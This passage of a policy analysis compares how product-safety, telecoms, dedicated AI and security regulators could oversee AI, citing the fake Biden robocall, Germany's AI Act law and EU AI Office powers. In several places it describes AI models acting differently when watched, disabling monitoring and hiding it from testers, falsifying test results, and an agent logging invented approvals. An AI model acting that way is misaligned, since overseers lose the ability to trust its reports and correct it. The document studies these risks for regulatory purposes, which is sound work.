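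Defenders of product law can reply that the danger of a product has always depended partly on its use. A chainsaw is far more dangerous in a crowded room than in a forest, and regulators therefore require manufacturers to consider foreseeable uses. NHTSA likewise considered inattentive drivers in the Autopilot case. Under the AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one also takes on the responsibilities of its provider.

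This reply works best when a product has few uses. Roads vary, but every car has the same basic task and NHTSA knows what a crash looks like. A general-purpose agent can work with thousands of combinations of tools, and a company can add another tool in an afternoon. The rule on changed purposes doesn't help with the booking agent either, because its purpose hasn't changed. Gardhouse and colleagues would look to laws that already govern the settings in which agents work, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. California and New York instead place duties on large developers, which avoids classifying each system but can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

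### Passing the test and failing in use

Product safety relies heavily on tests, and a test is misleading if the product behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and American regulators brought a case in 2015.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud was easier to prove than a similar problem in an AI model would be, because its engineers had written the software on purpose. Investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they don't. This can happen without anyone having programmed it, and the developer may not know.

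If an AI system behaves differently in tests than in use, defect law can deal with it once it has failed often enough. In 1975 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the wheels of General Motors trucks, that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal operation, without finding the engineering cause. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because it lets an authority act against a high-risk system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk. A regulator could use either rule without proving why a model behaved differently in a test, but it would need evidence of how the model behaves in use.

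Incident reports can supply that evidence. They are the best answer to the objection that tests miss too much, because they come from real use and can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. Few people would have designed a test in which another car throws a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, which then misidentifies the collision and pulls over with her underneath. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

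The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but only where there is a causal link to the system. With an agent, the cause may lie in the model, a connected tool, the permissions or a combination of these, and different companies may hold the relevant records. A company could spend months deciding whether it has anything to report. NHTSA's order avoids this delay because a company has to report a serious crash if the automation was on, and the agency can work out the cause later.

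An AI regulator could copy this rule by requiring a report whenever an agent was active shortly before a serious event, but it would first have to list those events. NHTSA can start from a physical impact, which is fairly easy to recognise. Agents cause harm in many other ways, so the list might include large unauthorised payments, deleted records and intrusions into other companies' computers. The booking agent's cancellations, which its log recorded as approved, would probably not qualify. A rule broad enough to cover them would also require reports of thousands of ordinary overbookings.

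## Telecoms and communications regulators

Telecoms regulators oversee the networks that carry calls, messages and data, and in some countries the online platforms that run on them. In 2026 Germany, like Belgium, gave its telecoms regulator the lead on the AI Act, against the wishes of its privacy authorities.

### Why Germany chose its network regulator

The Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur, regulates Germany's telecoms, energy, postal and rail networks. Its engineers also check radio equipment such as phones and Wi-Fi routers, and it can take illegal products off the market, so it was doing market surveillance long before the AI Act. In 2017 it banned My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions by sending their speech over the internet. The ban rested on a German telecoms law that prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects, so the agency never had to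 decide whether the doll's answers were suitable for children.

Heise's *AI regulation* covers a 2024 parliamentary hearing on who should enforce the AI Act. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association wanted the network agency to do it because he thought only a central authority could supervise companies equally closely across the country. Lajla Fetic, an expert on regulation, thought either the agency or the privacy authorities could do the job, but had doubts about the privacy authorities because the Act is mainly a product-safety law. Researchers from a university in Speyer had recommended the agency, partly because it already enforced the EU's law on online platforms. Start-ups mostly wanted to avoid dealing with several regulators at once.

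The privacy authorities had also put themselves forward. They objected most strongly when a draft bill gave high-risk AI in areas such as policing and justice to a new "independent chamber" inside the network agency. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, called the draft "a massive weakening of fundamental rights" on behalf of the state authorities, Heise reported. The authorities argued that the AI Act had already given them this work, and that its wording about alternative bodies was meant for countries with different legal traditions. A police force would also have to answer to two regulators, because the privacy authorities would keep their existing powers. The federal data protection commissioner did not join the protest.

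Parliament sided with the network agency, and the law took effect on 29 July 2026. The final text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides the work as follows:

| Where the AI is used | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Anything not assigned elsewhere, including critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers | Federal Network Agency |
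| High-risk uses in policing, border management, courts and elections | Independent chamber within the agency |
| Products under existing EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices | The authority that already checks the product |
| Regulated financial services | Mostly BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| State governments' own systems, journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities chosen under state law |

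The states had wanted the agency to do more. In March 2026 their chamber of parliament, the Bundesrat, asked for the clause that leaves products with their existing authorities to be deleted (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*), but the clause stayed in.

The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents. They may not take instructions from anyone when they sit as the chamber, and the staff who work for it answer only to them. The agency and the other supervisors must involve the privacy authorities when a case raises data protection issues, but the privacy authorities have no veto.

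One clause gives the critics a good argument. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can enforce them. If they do not agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. In the Dutch tax office case, by contrast, the regulator was an independent privacy authority. German privacy authorities can still act under data protection law, but nobody outside the government can make the ministry enforce the AI Act.

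The agency also has to promote AI. It must run a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies develop and test systems under its supervision, and it has a help desk for small businesses. Its president, Klaus Müller, called it "an enabler" for the AI industry (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Companies may be more open with a regulator that helps them. But the duty to promote AI also makes it a multiple-goal agency of the kind Biber studied, and it can count the enquiries it answers much more easily than the harms it prevents.

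### What network regulators usually find out

A phone call often passes through several companies, and each records where the call came from and where it went next. Investigators can follow these records back to the caller. American carriers also attach a digital label to many calls. The strongest label means the carrier knows its customer and vouches for the customer's right to use the number the recipient sees.

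Regulators also hear when a service stops working. American phone companies must tell the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could deprive users of at least 900,000 minutes of service in total, such as a half-hour failure that affects 30,000 people. Where telecoms regulators cover online platforms, as in Britain, they can also demand a platform's own assessment of the risks to its users.

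All of this information concerns traffic, services or users. Very little of it would help an investigator work out why an AI model behaved as it did.

### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the scheme worked.

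Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. A street magician turned it into a recording for $150, using voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. Kramer then had a calling firm send the message with a false caller ID, which showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

The borrowed number exposed the scheme within minutes. At about 6:17 pm a man who had received the message called the number back, and strangers had made ten more calls to it by about 8 pm. The next morning the number's owner reported the calls to the state attorney general.

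Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a call with a faked number. An industry group traced these calls by asking each phone company where it had got them. By the end of January the group had reached Lingo Telecom, the first carrier in the chain. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life's reply to an FCC subpoena, dated 7 February, identified the calling firm and Kramer. The magician did not go public until 23 February.

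On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. It told other American carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if the company did not fix the problem within 48 hours. Two days later the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law restricting calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", covers voices generated by AI. The law bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed to them.

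Lingo had wrongly given the calls the strongest caller-ID label, as JD Supra explains. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified out of 9,581. It doubled its usual $1,000 per call because the misconduct was deliberate and harmful.

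### What the FCC regulated

The FCC fined Kramer for sending a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, a violation that does not depend on what the caller says. The cloned voice was evidence of his intent and a reason for a larger fine, but the same call with a human impressionist's voice would have broken the same law.

The FCC did not strictly need its ruling on AI voices for this case either, because the message was a recording and the 1991 law already covered "prerecorded" voices. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation. Some variations on the scheme show where the FCC's powers stop, assuming that any calls go to mobile phones without consent:

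| What someone does | Caller-ID law broken? | Robocall law broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the fake Biden recording from a borrowed number | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same with a human impressionist's recording | Yes | Yes |
| Has an AI voice talk live to voters, from the sender's own number | No | Yes, under the 2024 ruling |
| Posts the fake recording on social media | No | No |
| Sells software that lets anyone clone the president's voice | No | No |

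Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, said the events "involved a phone call—and that means this agency has a role". The order names ElevenLabs as the source of the voice but does not penalise it. The case did not cover the company's safeguards against cloning a president's voice.

Regulating the call works whatever software the caller uses. A fraudster can download a free voice model that no company controls, but still has to get the call onto the phone network. But the FCC learns about one campaign at a time, so it would not find out from a case like this how often people use a popular voice tool for fraud.

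### What happened to the penalties and the rules

Lingo paid, but Kramer has refused to. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all state criminal charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. That November a federal judge ordered him to pay three voters $22,500 after he failed to appear in court. He said he would not pay that either, according to the Insurance Journal (2025).

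In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department proves the case to a jury, so people can ignore them, at least for a while. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that no interest builds up on the fine in the meantime, and that the FCC's factual findings carry no weight at the trial. The department has five years to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case.

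The FCC has more power over carriers than over a consultant who hires a calling firm, because a carrier cannot do business if other carriers refuse its calls. The agency was therefore quick to find the person responsible but has not been able to make him pay.

The restrictions on AI voices were still in place in October 2026, but the FCC was considering an exception. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked it to let political organisations use artificial or recorded voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. The group said this would help campaigns reach more voters, including in other languages. A decision could come as early as late October, days before the midterm elections, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). The exception would not legalise false caller IDs, so it would not have excused Kramer. But Tim Harper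 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse" close to an election.

### Ofcom and the chatbots outside its remit

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which makes online services assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users. Ofcom can learn of a danger from an assessment before anyone complains. But the Act was written around social media and search engines, and it covers chatbots only if they fit one of its categories.

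According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or can produce pornography.

Suppose that a companion app encourages a teenager to self-harm. If the app only lets the teenager talk to the chatbot, Ofcom may have no power to act. If the company adds a feature for sharing conversations with other users, or lets the chatbot search the web, the Act can apply, even though the conversation and the danger may be the same. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) points out that Ofcom could investigate Grok because it is built into X, a social media platform.

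Even when Ofcom can act, its case may not be about the main harm. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* reports that one of Ofcom's early penalties was a fine for weak age checks on an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of people. Better age checks would keep children off such a site but would not protect the people shown in the images.

The government moved to close the chatbot gap in 2026. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. The Act did not make this change itself but gave ministers new powers. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use these powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which does not need a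 new Act of Parliament.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, argued in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would probably need their own rules in the Act, which he considered already too prescriptive. Extending the Act's rules on illegal content to chatbots would also protect users only from what a chatbot shows them, so it would not help Ofcom discover that a model had deceived its developer's testers.

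### From networks to laboratories

Telecoms regulators are well placed to catch misuse that travels over a network, because carriers keep records of the traffic and a regulator can often stop it. They would struggle to learn what happens inside a developer's laboratory. If a model falsifies its own test results there, no carrier handles a suspicious call and no user sees anything harmful.

President Trump has considered giving the FCC a role in overseeing AI models themselves. In December 2025 he ordered it to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for the models that would override conflicting state laws. FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to start the process and said he was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. A reporting standard could give the FCC information about developers that it has never had, but the standard's legal basis is doubtful. Duane Morris'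 *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports the attorneys general's argument that their states' AI laws have nothing to do with limiting telecoms networks. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the campaign group Public Knowledge, says that the FCC has never claimed authority over AI.

Germany offers a better test, because its network agency already has a clear mandate beyond telecoms. It can demand documents from companies, bring in outside technical experts and inspect an AI system remotely through a software connection. Companies must also get its approval before they test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, although approval is automatic if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. In the sandbox, its staff can watch a system being developed before it goes on sale, so a telecoms regulator with the right legal powers can observe some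 AI development directly.

The agency will also learn about problems in other regulators' areas because it runs a central complaints desk for the AI Act and passes each complaint to the right authority. An authority that receives a complaint directly must send the agency a copy. Together, the complaints could reveal a pattern that no single regulator would notice, such as the same model causing trouble in banks and schools. The desk also addresses a 2024 warning from Lina Ehrig of the German consumer federation about a "frustrating ping-pong between authorities".

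None of this gives the agency much access to the laboratories that build the most capable models. The German law covers AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A privacy authority with the same mandate would face the same limits, so the law explains this blind spot better than the agency's telecoms background does.

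The agency's background could still affect how it uses its powers. The earlier prediction was that a telecoms regulator would neglect AI duties unrelated to communications, such as checks on hiring software. The Federal Network Agency may be an exception because it has taken on unfamiliar industries before. It began in 1998 as a regulator of telecoms and post, then added energy in 2005 and railways in 2006.

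It is too early to tell, since most of the high-risk rules the agency will enforce do not apply until December 2027. The independent chamber must send parliament its first annual report by 31 March 2027. That report will cover only the chamber's work over part of a year, but it should show whether the agency has started to build up staff and expertise for policing, borders and the courts.

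## Dedicated AI bodies

The EU's AI Office deals mainly with the AI laboratories that fall outside the German network agency's mandate. The European Commission created the Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, partly from teams that already worked on AI research and policy. Spain and Poland have also chosen purpose-built bodies. Britain has one that tests models but cannot regulate them. Several members of the US Congress want a federal AI board.

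### Why create a regulator for one technology?

Bassini (2023), in *Which Governance for AI?*, argued that every EU country should have an authority devoted to AI. Such an authority could hire specialists and look at AI as a whole, while an existing regulator sees only the part that concerns its own field, such as privacy or competition. Bassini also warned that some AI activities might not clearly fall under any existing regulator. A model that cheats in its developer's safety tests is a good example, because the cheating need not involve personal data, customers or injuries.

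Bassini admitted that such an authority would be unusual, because regulators normally oversee a market or protect an interest and are seldom responsible for a technology. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar complaint about internet law, comparing it to a "law of the horse". Courts hear plenty of cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, he argued, but a student learns more from studying contracts and negligence. By the same reasoning, fraud committed with AI belongs under the general law of fraud.

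Bassini sided with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who thought cyberspace raised new questions about what regulation could do. Technical rules for a fast-moving industry also need frequent revision by people who understand it. Under Bassini's plan, existing regulators would keep all their powers and the new authority would help them cooperate. But if the privacy authority still takes every privacy case, it is unclear what cases the new authority would have. The AI Act later solved this problem for the AI Office by giving model developers duties that no older agency enforced.

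American campaigners put more weight on recent failures. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. These arguments support stronger powers, which Congress could also give to an older agency.

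### Duties for the largest models

The AI Office's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rules apply. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The Office therefore has a legal hook before anyone has complained or been hurt. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate smaller models, and a provider can argue that its large model poses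 no systemic risk.

Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Signing it is voluntary, and Mätzler notes that providers can meet the requirements in other ways. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

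The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception as a possible source. The code requires developers to look for deception whatever they have told their customers, whereas a consumer agency can use a deceptive model mainly as evidence that a company broke a promise.

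The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

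The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough, so the provider can't wait for a full investigation. But the list of reportable incidents leaves out most near misses, and the hotel-booking agent's eleven cancellations would not qualify either. The AI Office is probably the regulator most interested in the agent's invented approvals, but it would hear of them only if the travel company discovered the false log entries and chose to report them.

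### From a tip to a recall

Suppose that an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that a model already on sale switches off the software monitoring it and hides this from testers. The Commission, acting through the Office, could respond in five steps:

1. It demands documents from the developer and interviews staff. The developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan points out.
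2. If the documents do not settle the matter, it evaluates the model or appoints outside experts to do so.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, it requires the developer to reduce the risk.
4. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or orders the developer to withdraw or recall it.
5. It fines the developer for breaking the rules or disobeying an order.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets evaluators demand a model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and access to the computers that run it. They can also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. Their access may go beyond what the developer gives its own employees.

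The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without this power, a developer could see the official tests and train its next model to pass them. A model may still recognise a test from its content, much as Volkswagen's software did, and access to the model's internal state could help evaluators deal with this. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to show Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. A regulator could try the same experiment, but it would need staff with rare skills.

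The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. In ordinary proceedings, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

Recalls work well for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw the model from every user within hours. If the developer has published the weights, a recall order will not retrieve the copies other people have. The best time to examine such a model is before publication, but the Act generally exempts testing before release, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Office's only publicly known enforcement so far appears to be the first step, the requests for information it began sending in August.

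### The Scientific Panel

A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to dangers. The European Commission recruited them for their expertise in areas such as model testing, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power, and most work at universities. At least in the AI Office's case, loss of control is an ordinary topic of discussion. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

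The panel's main power is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, to support an alert. Once the alert is complete, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to act. It can ask for more information before the two weeks begin, and it can close an alert without acting.

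When panel members need a company's documents to support their case, the expert leading the task can ask the Commission to demand them, but only if at least 20 members back the request. The Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary. If it agrees, only the lead expert and up to two colleagues working on the task see the documents.

These rules protect companies from weak accusations and leaks of trade secrets. They also make it hard for one expert to pursue a suspicion that colleagues do not yet share. The rules provide pay for work the Office requests but not for alerts members prepare on their own initiative, so members have little financial reason to pursue such suspicions.

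National authorities can also ask for the panel's help through the AI Office. This could matter a great deal for a small country whose regulator has no AI specialists.

### Spain and Poland

Spain created its AI agency, AESIA, in August 2023, about a year before the AI Act took effect. At first, the agency spent much of its time helping companies prepare for the Act through a regulatory sandbox and practical guides. Under a draft law from March 2025, it would share supervision with Spain's privacy authority, financial regulators and other bodies, each overseeing AI in its own area.

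Poland was the only EU country building a new institution to be its sole market surveillance authority for AI, according to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026). Lithuania had also chosen a single authority, but an existing one. France, by comparison, planned to involve 14 bodies.

The Polish government argued for a single AI commission mainly on the grounds that AI specialists are scarce. It would be expensive for every regulator to hire its own, and government agencies would compete for the same few candidates. A single commission avoids this but may know little about banking or broadcasting, so Poland gave seats on it to the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator.

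The commission could also issue binding opinions when companies ask whether a product counts as high-risk. The commission would then learn about some products before they cause trouble, although a company with something to hide is unlikely to ask.

Earlier drafts gave the commission its own bureau. The Finance Ministry objected to the cost, so the February 2026 draft put the supporting staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That ministry would control the staff and budget of a commission meant to be independent of it. An advisory council of 9 to 15 outside experts would add some scrutiny, but its members would be unpaid and their opinions non-binding.

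### Testing without the power to enforce

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, but its tests can lead companies to change their models. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had made changes in response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute about weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

Developers have cooperated less reliably on timing, and the institute has had no power to compel them. In 2023 leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute that access. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a later safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its testing. The company said it was keeping its commitments.

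One agency can find problems while another punishes companies. American aviation has worked this way for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine airlines or write safety rules, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both. Pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which runs the reporting system because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports it might use against them. AI companies could likewise be more open with testers who cannot fine them.

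The aviation system works partly because the law lets the safety board subpoena evidence and requires the Department of Transportation to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. The UK institute has no similar right to evidence, and no British regulator has to respond to its findings about a frontier model. Parliament could create both the right and the duty without turning the institute into a regulator. The EU's Scientific Panel has weak versions of both: it can ask for company documents, and the AI Office has to decide what to do about its alerts.

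### Proposals in Congress

Most of the American proposals would put AI specialists inside the Department of Commerce. In December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* proposed a new office there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026, starts with the department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

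The details of an AI board's design can matter more than its name. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its members would come from five government bodies and from outside government, including experts who work for AI developers. The board would design the tests that determine which capabilities pose a serious risk.

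Developers of frontier models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that did not would have a week to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The Attorney General would enforce the rule.

If the NSA found the model dangerous, however, it could only offer voluntary guidance to the company. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Warner's bill would therefore fix the access problem that the UK institute has, but it would still provide no way to make a company act on the findings.

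Warner's bill also defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition would include near misses, which the EU's code mostly leaves out. But reporting would be voluntary, so the broad definition might produce few reports.

In September 2026 Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced another bill with enforceable safety and security standards, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill provides for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it by early October.

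*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws. A federal regulator with stronger powers could then replace some of the state channels through which officials now learn of incidents, such as developers' reports to California. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September wanted Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules.

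### Too few people

Stan gives a figure of 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit, close to the figure of about 40 in the AI safety unit that Uuk cites from the New York Times. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These counts may overlap.

Mills says the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Even if all 36 evaluators worked only on these companies, each company would get about one. HSBC had six supervisors even under Britain's "light touch" regulation. The comparison is harsh because many of the companies have no systemic-risk model, but the most capable developers release new models several times a year.

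Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for the EU's AI Office to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects the present team to rely on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. If so, the Office will tend to miss the same hidden deceptions that older regulators miss.

The Office can hire outside experts and appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. A small team with full access to the weights could plausibly learn more than a large one reading company reports, but the Office has not yet published an evaluation that would show this.

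### Relying on the companies

Developers know their models better than any official, and they write most of the documents regulators read. If a company's own tests miss a dangerous behaviour, its report to the AI Office will omit it too. The Office's staff may also come to share the industry's view of which risks are realistic, much as bank regulators did before 2008.

The EU's rules limit some ties between its expert panel and AI providers. During their term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. When the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must consider their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Former employees of providers can serve on the panel, which includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Barring former employees would exclude many of the people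 who understand how these companies operate.

Access to models is the better safeguard because it lets evaluators check a company's claims themselves. The panel's members could also suggest tests that a developer has not thought of or would prefer not to run. Warner's board would have a harder time staying independent, since some of its members would work in the industry, but the bill requires them to disclose their interests and to stay out of decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers.

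### Political control

A body with a mandate to find dangerous AI can lose interest in doing so if the politicians who oversee it lose interest. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up in AI, and other units in the Office promote the technology. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A junior minister chairs Spain's agency, and Poland's commission would depend on a ministry for its staff.

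A government can easily move a subject off the agenda of a dedicated AI body. The clearest example so far is from the UK, where ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They did not need a new law to do this. The institute continued to study loss of control, so the change did not make it ignore the most severe risks.

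Political control also makes officials answerable for doing too little. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same German party as the Commission's president, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Independence would help protect an agency from ministers who want to weaken it, but would also make it harder for Parliament to speed up its work. The EU's panel is a partial solution, because its experts can issue an alert without the Commission's permission, though the Commission would still decide whether to act on it.

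### Discrimination and other everyday harms

An agency created to prevent disasters may overlook an AI system that discriminates against minority job applicants. The four risks named in the EU code all concern severe harm. Providers must also consider threats to fundamental rights, which the Commission lists as systemic risks, but the code gives them more discretion over whether such a threat is serious enough to need a full assessment.

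Some American proposals would go further in this direction. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a plan from the developer Anthropic that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Biased hiring software could harm thousands of people without approaching that threshold.

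The usual reply is that other agencies already deal with discrimination, and that a specialist body should concentrate on what they cannot handle. Sam Woods made the same case for separating the oversight of banks' soundness from the handling of customer complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, also covers ChatGPT. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher whose work Uuk summarises, considers it the main law for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. But a Commission team separate from the AI Office enforces it, and Böswald recommends that the two connect their risk assessments.

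This division of labour leaves a gap until the AI Act's delayed rules for uses such as recruitment take effect. National discrimination and privacy laws already apply, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Once the rules take effect, the main duties of the Spanish and Polish bodies will include overseeing everyday systems such as hiring software.

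## Security, emergency and financial agencies

Much of the US oversight of frontier models has gone to agencies outside the five usual homes while Congress debates where to put an AI board. The director of national intelligence leads the federal task force on AI. California sends reports of AI incidents to the office that handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York is putting its AI office in the department that supervises banks and insurers.

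### The case for each choice

The argument for security agencies overseeing AI starts from how useful a frontier model would be to an enemy. A foreign government could use one to find weaknesses in power grids, or could steal the model itself, and few ordinary regulators have faced such an opponent. Intelligence officials can also receive information that a company should not publish, such as an unrepaired flaw in a government website.

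California's Office of Emergency Services takes urgent calls at any hour and works with police, hospitals and utilities across the state. If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, this office would coordinate the response no matter who regulated the agent. Using this office also meant California did not have to create a new body. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models.

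New York's Department of Financial Services supervises companies whose failures, like those of AI developers, can hurt people well beyond their own customers. Since 2017 it has required most of these companies to appoint a head of information security, test their defences, certify every year that they comply, and report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The state's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline.

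### A task force with no legal powers of its own

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The task force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

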